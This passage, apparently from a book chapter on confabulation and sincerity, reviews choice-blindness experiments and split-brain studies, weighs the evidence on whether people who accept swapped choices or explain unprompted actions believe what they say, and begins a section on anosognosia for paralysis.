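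Most explanations are harder to place. "She has a nice face", for example, fits both women. The researchers arranged the explanations in eight categories between confabulation and truth. They put "I simply love this girl" nearer the confabulated end, because it expresses strong feeling about a face the person had rejected, and "I don't know" nearer the truthful end. Only explanations in the two outermost categories can be classified with certainty.

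The category at the truthful end contains explanations that fit only the original choice. One participant said he chose a woman because she smiled, while holding a picture of a solemn-looking woman. Perhaps he still remembered his real reason and never checked it against the picture, or perhaps he had noticed the swap and was tactfully answering about the woman he had actually chosen. Johansson and his co-workers describe such remarks as traces of the original intention. A later team, discussed below, counted them as reports of a mismatch, so part of the disagreement over how many swaps people notice comes from different definitions of noticing.

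Even a participant who gives a specific confabulation may not be explaining his past choice. He might hear "Why did you choose her?" as "What do you like about her?" and point out the woman's dark hair, much as Bortolotti's Swati took "why" as a request to justify her choice. If participants were doing this, one might expect them to use the present tense more after a swap, but they did not. And a participant who says he chose a woman *because* of her dark hair is making a claim about the past, which the experimenter knows to be false.

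### Asking people whether they noticed

After the experiment, the interviewer asked participants increasingly specific questions: what they thought of the experiment, whether anything about it was odd, and whether anything about the pictures was strange. Few people volunteered anything. If the interviewer had stopped after the second question, the researchers would have recorded only one detection beyond those made during the task.

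The interviewer then asked anyone who had still shown no suspicion to imagine an experiment in which the researchers secretly swapped the chosen faces. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would notice such a swap. The interviewer then explained what had happened and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Many people were surprised, and some could hardly believe it. Those who now said they had suspected something went through their pictures and picked out the ones they thought were swapped. To allow for people who had kept their suspicions to themselves, the researchers counted correct picks even from participants who also picked pictures that had not been swapped.

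The 84% is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because someone who had spotted the swaps and kept quiet would also say, correctly, that she would notice them. The question is useful mainly because it gives her an easy chance to mention the swaps.

Her reaction to the full explanation is better evidence, but she has reasons to misreport whether she noticed the switch. Saying that she noticed would mean admitting to the experimenter that she had invented her reasons, but if she was fooled, she might prefer to say that she had suspected it. The interview can't show which motive was stronger.

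Johansson and his co-workers conceded that they would probably have recorded more detections if they had asked people to judge every trial as it happened. They did not because they wanted to imitate ordinary decisions, in which nobody expects a trick. They had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them.

### From faces to jam, morals and politics

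Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, counts at least 60 studies that have reproduced choice blindness. In one, customers at a shop stall chose between jams by taste and between teas by smell, and researchers then secretly gave them the one they had rejected. In others, researchers altered people's survey answers. Five of the studies on Vogel's list concern political judgments and two concern moral ones, and in both areas people have defended positions opposed to those they had just stated.

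People are fooled much less often when they know and care more about the choice. Children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps, and people correct altered political answers more often when they hold strong views on the subject. The low detection rate for unfamiliar faces is therefore not a reliable guide to choices that matter to someone.

Accepting a swapped choice can also affect later choices. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up with faces, found that people who had accepted a swap were later more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and rated it as more attractive. Other studies have found that such changes last at least a week. But *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant shift in preferences when 80 people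 chose again after a plain swap.

Politeness is an unlikely explanation wherever preferences did shift, because someone who was just humouring the experimenter would have no reason to go on preferring the face they hadn't chosen afterwards. But a shift doesn't show that people were unaware of the swap. Someone might notice it, decide that the second face was just as nice, and stick with that judgment.

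### Making it easier to object

If people keep quiet because they trust the experimenter or don't want to cause trouble, they should report more swaps when objecting is easier. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her co-workers used an elicitation interview, which guides a person through a detailed account of how she made a choice. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues report in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that detection in that study was 33% without the interview and 80% with it.

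Such a large difference is hard to explain if people have no access to what they chose. But it doesn't show that the people who missed the swaps without an interview secretly knew about them. The interview may have brought back a memory that people would otherwise have ignored, or made them concentrate on the pictures more than usual.

In a study published in 2025, Marchant and his co-workers instead tried to change people's opinion of the experimenter. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer. To explain each choice, they clicked on one of six features, such as the eyes or the nose, or on a seventh button, "I chose the other card". There were 15 pairs, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, as in the original study.

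Between the eighth and ninth pairs, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error message. The students went to get help, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix the problem. He was confident and capable with one group, but admitted to the other that he didn't really have the skills for this kind of error. The third group saw no error and had no visit.

| Group | Noticed first swap (before the error) | Noticed second swap | Noticed third swap |
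|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Just after meeting the incompetent researcher, 44% of students reported a swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about 12 people and about three. By the third swap, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

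Two further experiments found the same thing on a smaller scale. In one, the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the students who heard criticism, 25% reported the first swap, compared with none of those who heard praise. In the other, 442 people online read a welcome message that made the researchers seem either experienced or inexperienced. In both experiments, the difference had disappeared by the second swap.

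The students who distrusted the researchers were also slightly more likely to report a swap that had not happened, at 2.9% against 0.4% in the second experiment and 3.9% against 2.4% in the third. This suggests that they needed less evidence before pressing the button, and they were probably not seeing the faces any better. Marchant and colleagues propose that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which a person reports only if it is strong enough.

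An incompetent experimenter could lower that threshold in two ways, with very different implications for sincerity. People might think a mistake more likely, and so stop blaming the feeling on their own bad memory. In that case, those who trusted the experimenter sincerely believed that the card was right. Or people might feel less awkward about pointing out a mistake to someone who already makes them, in which case those who kept quiet may have known the card was wrong. Marchant and his co-workers favour the first explanation but can't rule out the second.

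Their set-up counts against awkwardness as the main cause. The students let about four in five swaps pass, even though they sat in a booth and could object without talking to anyone, with one click on a button labelled for saying that they had chosen the other card.

Vogel did the most to remove people's reasons for keeping quiet about swaps they noticed. In an online experiment with 200 people, half took the usual test, and the other half were told beforehand that there would be swaps and that they should try to catch them. People who took the usual test missed 58% of the swaps, while those told to look for them missed 24%. The original researchers were right that most people would catch the swaps if they were looking for them, but overestimated how easy it would be.

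When people who have been told to report swaps don't report one, they have missed it rather than kept quiet out of politeness. Assuming that looking for swaps doesn't make people worse at noticing them, participants in the ordinary version must also have missed at least 24% of swaps, or about two in five of those they didn't report. It is unclear whether they noticed the other unreported swaps, because the instructions made people more watchful as well as more willing to speak.

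Vogel and colleagues also showed that people can be honestly mistaken about which face they chose. Their 80 participants chose a face by dragging a mouse cursor to it. When the faces were swapped without any interference with the cursor, participants accepted the wrong face 77% of the time. On other trials, the computer forced the cursor towards the face they didn't want. If they were then shown that face, they accepted it only 27% of the time. If they were instead shown the face they had wanted, they rejected it 59% of the time, saying with high confidence that they preferred the other one.

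Politeness can't explain that last result, since these people mistakenly objected. They seem to have inferred which face they had chosen from where the cursor went. Someone who relies on such clues instead of remembering the face could just as sincerely accept a wrong face when the cursor moves normally.

### Wider pupils and later memories

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025 by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, is the most direct challenge to choice blindness so far. The researchers argue that many people who appear to be fooled show covert detection, meaning they register that something is wrong without saying so. They measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise and arousal, and asked them afterwards which swaps they remembered.

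In the first of two experiments, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had the higher rating in a photography competition. In the second, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white, as in the original study. Each person made 30 choices, eight of which ended in a swap. The chosen or swapped picture appeared on a screen for five seconds while a camera recorded the participant's pupils. The participant then explained the choice aloud.

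During the experiment, the researchers did not tell people about the swaps or encourage them to report anything. Afterward, they asked whether people had noticed anything special, explained the swaps, and gave each person a sheet of all 30 pairs on which to mark the swapped ones.

| | Photographs (41 people, 328 swaps) | Faces (23 people, 184 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported during the task | 56% | 60% |
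| Picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Neither reported nor picked out | 7% | 26% |
| Unreported swaps that people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |

With photographs, only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap at the time, but 31 picked it out in the memory test afterwards. On average, each person wrongly marked fewer than one of the 22 pairs without a swap, so they weren't marking pairs at random. The ten people who never reported a swap at the time still picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight. Thirty people mentioned the changes before the researchers had explained anything, so most participants were not simply claiming in hindsight to have known.

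People also had ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Nine of the ten who never said anything thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who reported some of the swaps said they first thought they had pressed the wrong key, and about half suspected an error in the experiment. Such people seem to have waited until they were sure. One told the experimenter on the second swap that this had now happened twice.

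In both experiments, pupils were wider after swaps than on ordinary trials, even when people did not report the swap. Grassi and colleagues found no difference in pupil size between reported and unreported swaps. They describe their results as "conclusive evidence" of covert detection.

### How conclusive is the evidence?

With the photographs, many people almost certainly noticed swaps and did not report them. They said so, most of them before hearing the explanation, and they could identify the pictures. The evidence is weaker on how often this happens, whether it happens with faces, and what the pupils add.

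Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. That figure combines 83% for photographs with 29% for faces. Since the original experiment and most of its successors used faces, the lower figure is more relevant, although it is probably an underestimate. People later picked out only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to out loud, so the memory test misses many swaps that people noticed.

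Participants marked 53% of the swaps they had reported, and wrongly marked about 9% of the face pairs that had no swap. If they marked silently noticed swaps at the first rate and missed swaps at the second, they must have noticed a little under half of the unreported swaps to have marked 29% of them overall. This correction is only an estimate, since silently noticed swaps may be easier to forget than reported ones. But it fits well with Vogel's experiment, in which people failed to notice at least two in five of the swaps they did not report.

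The memory test could also make people seem more aware than they were. A participant who looks at a pair again may see that she prefers the left-hand photograph, remember talking about the right-hand one, and infer that they were swapped. She would then correctly mark the pair as swapped without having noticed anything at the time. Grassi and his co-workers list this kind of inference among their study's limitations. The risk is greater for the early swaps, because someone who has since caught several would have good reason to reinterpret a vague unease about the first.

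The pupil results should ideally settle this, since they were recorded when the picture appeared. The most informative cases are swaps that people neither reported nor picked out afterwards. If pupils widened only when people knew about a swap, they should be no wider on these trials than on ordinary ones. The photograph experiment had only 16 such trials with usable recordings, from 11 people, and their pupils were not significantly wider than on ordinary trials. There may have been no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to find one. The same problem affects the finding that reported and unreported swaps did not differ.

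In the face experiment, people's pupils did widen on swaps they neither reported nor picked out. Grassi and his co-workers take this to mean that people noticed these swaps too, but their pupils could equally have widened without their knowing why. Pupils respond to surprise and mental effort, and neither requires the thought "this is not the face I chose". The widening could be a sign of implicit awareness, in which a person's body or behaviour registers a fact she would sincerely deny. A simpler possibility is that people's pupils respond differently to a picture they like less, whether or not they remember rejecting it.

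The authors reject the idea of an unconscious response because nearly everyone in both experiments said afterwards that they had noticed the changes. But someone can know by the end that swaps occurred and still have missed some of them. In the face experiment, only about half of those who answered had mentioned the changes before the researchers explained them, while all 22 who answered afterwards said they had noticed. Some of the 22 may have been reluctant to admit they had been fooled.

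An earlier pupil study came to the opposite conclusion. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) summarises an experiment, a version of which was published in 2023. In it, 76 people each made 36 choices between faces, eight of which ended in a swap. They reported 59% of the swaps, almost exactly the same share as in the Tübingen face experiment. Their pupils were wider and their responses faster when they reported a swap than when they did not. Pärnamets argued that this helps to rule out that participants were just going along with what the experimenter seemed to want, presumably because a person who has noticed a swap should show much the same pupil width and response speed whether or not she mentions it.

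According to Grassi and his co-workers, pupils in the 2023 version were also wider after unreported swaps than on ordinary trials. Vogel says there was very little difference in the same study. An intermediate response would be expected if people had noticed some of the unreported swaps and missed others, or if they had missed all of them but still registered a weak mismatch. Pärnamets and his co-workers did not give people a memory test, so their study can't distinguish these possibilities. They attributed the wider pupils to mental effort.

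Brain scans give some support to the idea that most people who do not report a swap have not noticed it. Vogel and others scanned 57 people during a face task and found that areas involved in monitoring rewards and errors were more active when people reported a swap. When people did not report a swap, no area was more active than usual. If most of the silent participants had noticed, their brains should presumably have reacted in some of the same ways. But failing to find a difference in a brain scan is weak evidence that none exists.

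It is also unclear how far the Tübingen results apply to the original card trick. People at a computer can blame a wrong key or a bug, but someone who points at a photograph and is then handed a card by the experimenter cannot. She may trust the card more and so really be fooled, or she may notice the switch but find it harder to say so, because that would mean accusing the person in front of her. Grassi and his co-workers acknowledge the difference but see no reason why covert detection should occur only on computers. That is reasonable, but they have no measurements of how common it was in the card version.

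Studies of personality have not helped much. Vogel reports that people who score high on compliance, or on wanting to make a good impression, are no more likely than others to accept a swap, while Grassi and his co-workers describe the findings on personality as mixed. In any case, even people who are not unusually compliant may assume that an odd picture is part of the experiment.

### What silence can mean

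Choice blindness experiments still provide some of the clearest cases of confabulation in healthy people. If a participant is told to watch for swaps, misses one, and then explains why she chose the face she had actually rejected, she very probably believes the false reason she gives. But the experiments no longer support the assumption that everyone who fails to object to a swap has missed it and believes the reason they give.

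In both Tübingen experiments, participants were less likely to report a swap when they had little confidence in their choice. One described a choice as "50:50", and another said that the two pictures were similar but that the one on the screen looked more vivid. If she had come to prefer that picture, her remark sincerely described what she thought at that point, but it was still false as an explanation of her choice, because she had chosen the other one.

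Others deferred to the experimenter. Suppose a participant faintly remembers choosing the other face, but assumes the card must be right because researchers don't hand people the wrong one. She then believes she chose the face in her hand, and her explanation is sincere. But unlike Freya, who had no way to detect the influence of position, she has some evidence of the truth and sets it aside. The results with the incompetent researcher suggest that a small change in her circumstances might lead her to use it.

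A person who notices the swap but doesn't mention it knows that she is giving reasons for a choice she did not make, so she is not confabulating. She is not necessarily lying either. In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never reported a swap said that they had made up reasons for the picture they were shown, but nearly all ten thought that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. If they assumed that the experimenter knew about the swaps, they were not trying to deceive him and were doing what they took the task to be. Someone who thought that she had pressed the wrong key, and praised the picture to cover up her mistake, comes closer to concealment.

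Nobody has found a way to tell these people apart by their explanations. One participant in the photograph experiment reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but still gave reasons for choosing the pictures, and those reasons contained no sign that anything was wrong.

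## Split-brain patients: explaining an action the speaker did not start

Someone who receives the wrong photograph may still remember the right one, so split-brain patients offer better evidence of sincerity. Surgeons have cut the main route by which information about the true cause of an action could reach the part of the brain that produces speech. In the best-known experiments, researchers got one hemisphere to start an action and then asked the patient aloud to explain it, and the answer came from the other hemisphere.

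### Sending a picture to half a brain

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, joins the two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it as a last resort in severe epilepsy, to stop seizures from spreading between them. They usually leave several smaller connections in place, and both hemispheres still share a brain stem. The operation is now rare, and its effects are hard to spot in daily life. In an interview for MPR News' *The roots of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga recalls that before the 1960s the operation seemed to have no effects.

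Gazzaniga, then a student of Roger Sperry's, helped to discover the effects by sending information to one hemisphere at a time. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain* explains that each eye takes in the whole view, but signals from the left half of the view go to the right hemisphere and signals from the right half go to the left. To reach only one hemisphere, researchers ask the patient to look at a dot in the middle of a screen, then show a picture or word on one side for a fraction of a second, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. Covering one eye would not work, because each eye sends signals to both hemispheres. The corpus callosum would normally share the information at once, but in a split brain most of it stays in the hemisphere that received it.

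In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. A split-brain patient can therefore name a picture that appears to the right of the dot, but typically says he saw nothing if it appears to the left. Yet his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can point to a matching object. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) quotes a similar example involving touch from the neuroscientist Michael Miller. If a patient has her eyes closed and someone puts a comb in her left hand, she can't say what it is, but when told to use it, she runs it through her hair.

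### The chicken claw and the snow scene

In the late 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux wondered how patients would explain actions that the right hemisphere had started. They tested P.S., a right-handed boy whose surgeon had cut his entire corpus callosum in January 1976.

The researchers showed P.S. a chicken's claw on the right of a screen and a snow scene on the left, so the claw reached only his left hemisphere and the snow only his right. They then asked him to point to related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken to match the claw, and his left to a shovel to match the snow. Gazzaniga described the trial in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) and again in the MPR News interview. When the researchers asked P.S. why he had picked those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the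 chicken shed".

To explain the shovel correctly, P.S. would have had to mention the snow. But only his right hemisphere had seen the snow scene. It could not speak, and surgery had cut the connection that would have carried the information to his left hemisphere. His left hemisphere had seen the claw, and he could see both his hands and the pictures they were pointing to. A chicken shed neatly connects a claw, a chicken and a shovel. A stranger who had seen everything except the snow scene might have told the same story, which is what we would expect if P.S. had no inside information about why his left hand chose the shovel.

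P.S. could also read with his right hemisphere, so the researchers could send it instructions. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a trial in which the command was "stand up". P.S. stood up, and when the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

These trials establish falsity more directly than the stocking study because the researchers themselves supplied the cause of one person's action on one occasion. The reply about stretching is the clearer confabulation, because "I needed to stretch" is a claim about the speaker's own motive. In the other reply, P.S. said correctly that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed, but he did not say that this was why he had pointed. Like Bortolotti's Swati, he may have been justifying the choice by offering a sensible link between the pictures.

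Gazzaniga infers from the anatomy that the left hemisphere could not have known the cause. Another experiment with P.S. tested this more directly. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977, *A Divided Mind*) asked him questions with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?", and then flashed the missing words, "are you?", on the left. P.S. answered by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. He could not say what the flashed words were on any of these trials.

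P.S. could not have been concealing the real reason for his actions, because the cut kept it from reaching the hemisphere that spoke. But he might have known that he had no idea why he had stood up, and said something sensible to avoid looking foolish. Gazzaniga writes that the explanation of the shovel came "quick as a flash", and LeDoux and colleagues recall in their 2020 account that P.S. routinely took his unexplained actions in stride. Both fit honest belief better than bluffing, though a boy who had sat through many such sessions could also have learned to bluff quickly.

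### The interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux thought these answers came from a general process in the left hemisphere, which they called the interpreter. On their theory, many brain systems can start behaviour without passing information about its cause to the system that produces speech. The person then notices what he is doing, and the interpreter combines this with any other available information to form a plausible explanation. He takes this explanation for his own reason, so he experiences himself as a single agent even when separate systems drive his behaviour.

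The researchers used Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why people would do this. According to Festinger, a mismatch between what people expect and what happens causes stress, which they try to reduce. On this account, P.S. became aware that his body had done something he hadn't initiated, and inventing a reason relieved the stress.

This explanation makes P.S. look less innocent. If he noticed, even for a moment, that he had not decided to stand up, he had evidence against "I needed to stretch" before he said it. And if he came to believe it because it was more comfortable, he was closer to self-deception than Freya was. A simpler version of the theory avoids this problem. P.S. finds himself standing, assumes as anyone would that he had a reason, and infers the most likely one. His recorded answers are consistent with both versions.

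Gazzaniga argues that the interpreter also works in people with intact brains. He told MPR News that the answer about the chicken shed had made him realise that "we do that all day long". He said people have all sorts of separate impulses and emotions and constantly spin them into a story that fits.

His Scientific American article offers some experimental support for this, partly from memory tests in which people usually claim to remember some things that were not in the material. When split-brain patients took such tests, the left hemisphere produced many false reports and the right did not. Miller also found that left prefrontal regions became active when people with intact brains recalled false memories.

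The article also describes a guessing game that George Wolford used. A light appears at the top or bottom of a screen in random order, but at the top 80% of the time. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People instead try to work out the sequence, and are right only 68% of the time. That is exactly the score to expect from someone who guesses "top" on 80% of trials and "bottom" on 20%, with no idea which trials are which:

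0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

When split-brain patients play a guessing game using only the right hemisphere, they settle on the top button, as rats tend to. When they use only the left, they search for a pattern, and they always offer a theory when asked to explain.

Both findings fit the idea that the left hemisphere looks for order and fills gaps, but neither concerns people's reasons for what they do. Someone who sees a pattern in random lights is wrong about the lights, but he may be right that he pressed the bottom button because of the pattern he thought he saw. The comparison between the hemispheres is also uneven, because a hemisphere that can't speak has little chance to produce outlandish theories. P.S. could have spelled out explanations with his left hand, but the questions in the 1977 report were about names, preferences and plans, not his reasons for doing something.

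The argument for sincerity is even harder to extend to healthy people. P.S. couldn't mention the snow because of a surgical cut that they don't have. Healthy people may be just as unable to report some causes of their behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but researchers have to demonstrate this separately for each kind of cause. The interpreter theory implies that people who don't know the true reason for an action will often come up with another and believe it. It provides no way to tell whether a particular person knows the true reason, and someone who knows it but would rather not mention it can also give a plausible explanation.

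### How often do patients say "I don't know"?

These exchanges come from very few people. The evidence on split-brain patients comes from decades of work with a relatively small group, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review whose twelve authors include researchers on both sides of the main dispute. Very few of these patients could have taken part in the "stand up" trial, because it requires a right hemisphere that can read. P.S. had more language in his right hemisphere than any earlier split-brain patient, and the 1977 report warns against treating what was possible in his case as normal. Gazzaniga later decided that his first three patients had been unusual too, and that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language.

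Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found a similar limitation in TJ, a 52-year-old woman with a completely cut corpus callosum. When told to make simple gestures with her left hand, such as a thumbs-up, she managed only 4 out of 12, but she correctly copied all nine gestures they showed her. Her left hand worked well, so her right hemisphere probably couldn't understand much speech.

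It is also unclear how often patients admitted that they didn't know why they had acted. LeDoux and colleagues write that explanations came routinely, and Gazzaniga's article gives the chicken shed as an example, but neither reports how many times the researchers asked or how many times the patient said "I don't know". According to a Macmillan Learning textbook (2024), a patient who obeys the command "Walk" does not say "I don't know" but improvises, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke." If he then got one, that would be some evidence that he meant it, as it is when memory patients act on their false memories.

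The textbook's generalisation is too broad. de Haan and colleagues describe a recorded demonstration in which a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it, but the review does not report that he made up a reason. MPR News describes another patient, Karen, whose left hand would undress or slap her against her will. She did not explain these actions as her own. Speakers can evidently disown what a hand does, perhaps especially when they can't think of a respectable reason for it.

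The researchers' question also encouraged patients to give an explanation. "Why did you do that?" implies both that the patient did it and that he had a reason, and Gazzaniga remembers asking it "sort of confrontationally". Ericsson and Simon complained that the electric-shock study invited hypotheses in the same way. It would have been fairer to let P.S. choose between giving a reason, saying "I don't know" and saying that his hand had moved by itself, and to count his answers over many trials. The existing exchanges show that someone can explain an action without having access to its cause, but not how readily he would do so if he felt free to say that he didn't know.

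In the newest example, which is also an anecdote, Bekir and her co-workers asked TJ to copy patterns with coloured blocks. With her right hand, TJ couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and after some effort she said that there was something wrong with her vision. She then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. The researchers think her remark may have come from the interpreter, but they admit that they did not measure this. However, her left hemisphere was controlling the hand that failed, so she was not explaining an action that her right hemisphere had started. The left hemisphere also tends to be worse at spatial tasks, so blaming her vision may have been a fair attempt to describe her difficulty in seeing how the blocks fit together.

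### How divided are these patients?

The argument that P.S. was sincere depends on the snow scene not having reached the part of his brain that produced the explanation. In 2017 Yair Pinto and his co-workers challenged the usual view of what split-brain patients can do. According to the summary by de Haan and colleagues, their patient could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, either aloud or with either hand. He was better at matching pictures shown on the left and better at naming those shown on the right, but how he responded made no difference. Pinto's group argued that the operation divides perception but leaves the control of action unified.

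Other researchers explained this apparent unity differently. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga suggested that patients learn to cue themselves. One hemisphere could start a tiny movement of the eyes or face, which the other could use to work out where a picture was or which of a few familiar items it showed. Michael Corballis and others pointed to the connections deeper in the brain that surgeons leave uncut. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side.

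A split-brain patient can appear to have combined two ideas in his brain when he has not. In an experiment that Gazzaniga ran with Alan Kingstone, a patient saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, and drew a bow and arrow. When the words were "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky over a picture of a scraper instead of a tall building. Each hemisphere had directed the hand in turn, and the two ideas were combined only on the paper.

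The 2020 review, to which Pinto, Volz and Corballis all contributed, concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. It also suggested that when patients said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw. If so, P.S. could have known that something had flashed on the left without knowing that it was snow. He would still have had no access to the reason for choosing the shovel, but he would have had a hint that his explanation was incomplete.

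A more serious possibility is that patients know what they saw and just can't say it. In one experiment, researchers flashed a digit to Joe's left. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that, although one hemisphere seemed to be helping the other, Joe may have known the number all along and needed help finding the word. Trouble finding words doesn't explain P.S.'s answer about the chicken shed well. People who can't find a word usually talk around it or say they are stuck, whereas P.S. gave a fluent answer about something else.

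Some influence can also cross between the hemispheres without the patient knowing its source. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* notes that an emotional stimulus that reaches only one hemisphere still affects the judgments of the other. A patient might therefore feel uneasy because of a picture he can't describe, and correctly report the unease even if he misidentifies its cause.

More recent studies reach different conclusions. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto and others report that a split-brain patient no longer combined visual information from the two sides automatically, but could still do so deliberately. The patient was unaware that the automatic process had failed. The researchers take this as support for the view that the conscious mind stays unified while unconscious processing is divided.

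The 2025 study by Bekir and colleagues, including Volz and Gazzaniga, favours the traditional view. The researchers tested four patients, three of whom had a completely cut corpus callosum. The patients said how many fingers an experimenter was holding up on either side, indicated where he had touched their fingers, and named objects they could feel but not see. The table gives the number of correct answers out of total trials.

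| Patient | Fingers on the right / left | Touch shown on same hand / other hand | Objects in right hand / left hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT (partly cut) | 4 of 4 / 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 / 4 of 5 |
| NR (fully cut) | 4 of 5 / 2 of 5 | 7 of 8 / 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| TJ (fully cut) | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | 26 of 26 / 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 / 0 of 1 |
| LJ (fully cut) | no result | 3 of 4 / 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 / 1 of 5 |

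TJ's results are the clearest. She had only one left-hand trial in the naming task because she kept insisting that she felt nothing in that hand. Yet she could accurately locate a touch on it when she answered with the same hand. If she had been pretending to feel nothing, she would hardly have done so well at locating touches.

The evidence from NR is less clear. He correctly identified three objects with his left hand, which Bekir and her co-workers treat as no better than chance. They set chance at 20% because there were five objects. But unless NR knew which objects to expect, he could hardly have guessed three of them. Either he picked up some other cue, or a little information from his left hand was reaching speech even without a corpus callosum. There were too few trials to tell which.

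BT is the most surprising patient. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but had to stop because of a congested artery, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. The researchers expected BT to do well only on the visual tasks, but about six years after the operation he passed all the tasks. A companion study of the patients' brain activity, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, also found full integration in BT, and Miller told Fernandez that BT's brain looked normal. The team suspects that it had reorganised around the remaining fibres, since some earlier patients with a similar remnant had difficulties in tests within months of surgery.

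A complete cut largely eliminated the usual coordination between the hemispheres, although an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated. These patients' behaviour still showed signs of disconnection, so activity on the two sides can rise and fall together even when the patient cannot say what the non-speaking side received.

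Knowing that a speaker has had split-brain surgery isn't enough to judge their self-explanation. If BT gave a false reason for something his left hand had done, his operation would be no evidence that he lacked the true one. Researchers need to check that the particular information didn't reach the hemisphere that was speaking, as they did when they asked P.S. to name the flashed words. What a patient can report can also change with time. Another patient, J.W., began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation, and could then talk about things that only that hemisphere had seen.

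### Who is being sincere?

Even when the connection between the hemispheres is completely cut, only the part of the brain that speaks lacks access to the true cause of the action. Information about the snow scene was still in P.S.'s brain and guided his left hand to the shovel. So "the patient did not know why he pointed" is true if "the patient" means the speaker, but doubtful if it means the whole person.

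How doubtful it is depends on how much of a mind the right hemisphere has. P.S.'s right hemisphere supported far more than reflexes. When questions went to that side, his left hand spelled his name as "Paul" and his favourite girl as "Liz". It spelled "automobile race" as the job he would pick, although he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He also rated words on a scale from good to bad, and his ratings were more negative when the words went to his right hemisphere. In a similar test about a month later, the two sides gave the same rating for 12 of 16 words. In 1977 LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each of his hemispheres had its own consciousness.

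If they were right, one conscious subject did not know the true reason and could sincerely give a false one, while the other knew it but could not speak. Neither was lying, and the silent one was not concealing anything either.

But de Haan and colleagues also consider the possibility that a split-brain patient is a single subject whose information is poorly integrated. In that case the same person saw the snow, pointed to the shovel because of it, and then said something else. He may still have been sincere, but one would have to argue that he couldn't use the information when he spoke, rather than that he didn't have it. They mention intermediate views too, on which two subjects share some experiences but not others.

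Researchers often write that the left hemisphere "knows" something or "makes up" a story. This convenient wording treats the speaking part of the patient as a separate person, which is one of the points in dispute. The same problem arises with some patients who deny that they are paralysed, and with language models, whenever information the speaker doesn't report still affects behaviour.

A split-brain patient who explains an action that the speaking hemisphere did not start is roughly like a press officer who doesn't know why her company closed a factory, works out a likely reason, and gives it to a journalist in good faith. She is sincere, but it would be odd to conclude that the company doesn't know the reason. The journalist might learn more by asking someone else who works there. Researchers could similarly question P.S.'s right hemisphere by giving his left hand letters to spell answers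 with, but in most split-brain patients the right hemisphere has too little language to answer.

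## Anosognosia: denying one's own paralysis

Some stroke patients deny that they are paralysed. Their condition, anosognosia for hemiplegia, is unawareness that one side of the body no longer moves. It usually follows damage to the right half of the brain, with paralysis of the left arm and leg. Unlike P.S., these patients have had no surgery that cut them off from the relevant information, and the evidence of their paralysis, a motionless arm, is often in their lap.

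The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined "anosognosia" in 1914, from the Greek for lack of knowledge of illness. According to the 2025 review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, he described two patients who were unaware of their paralysis or, he added, seemed to be. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, report that he excluded patients with dementia and concluded that the rest were not feigning. But he also thought that some might be denying their paralysis because denial protected them, as Gainotti (2026) notes, and neurologists still argue about that. They have since extended the word to many other conditions, including Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric disorders.

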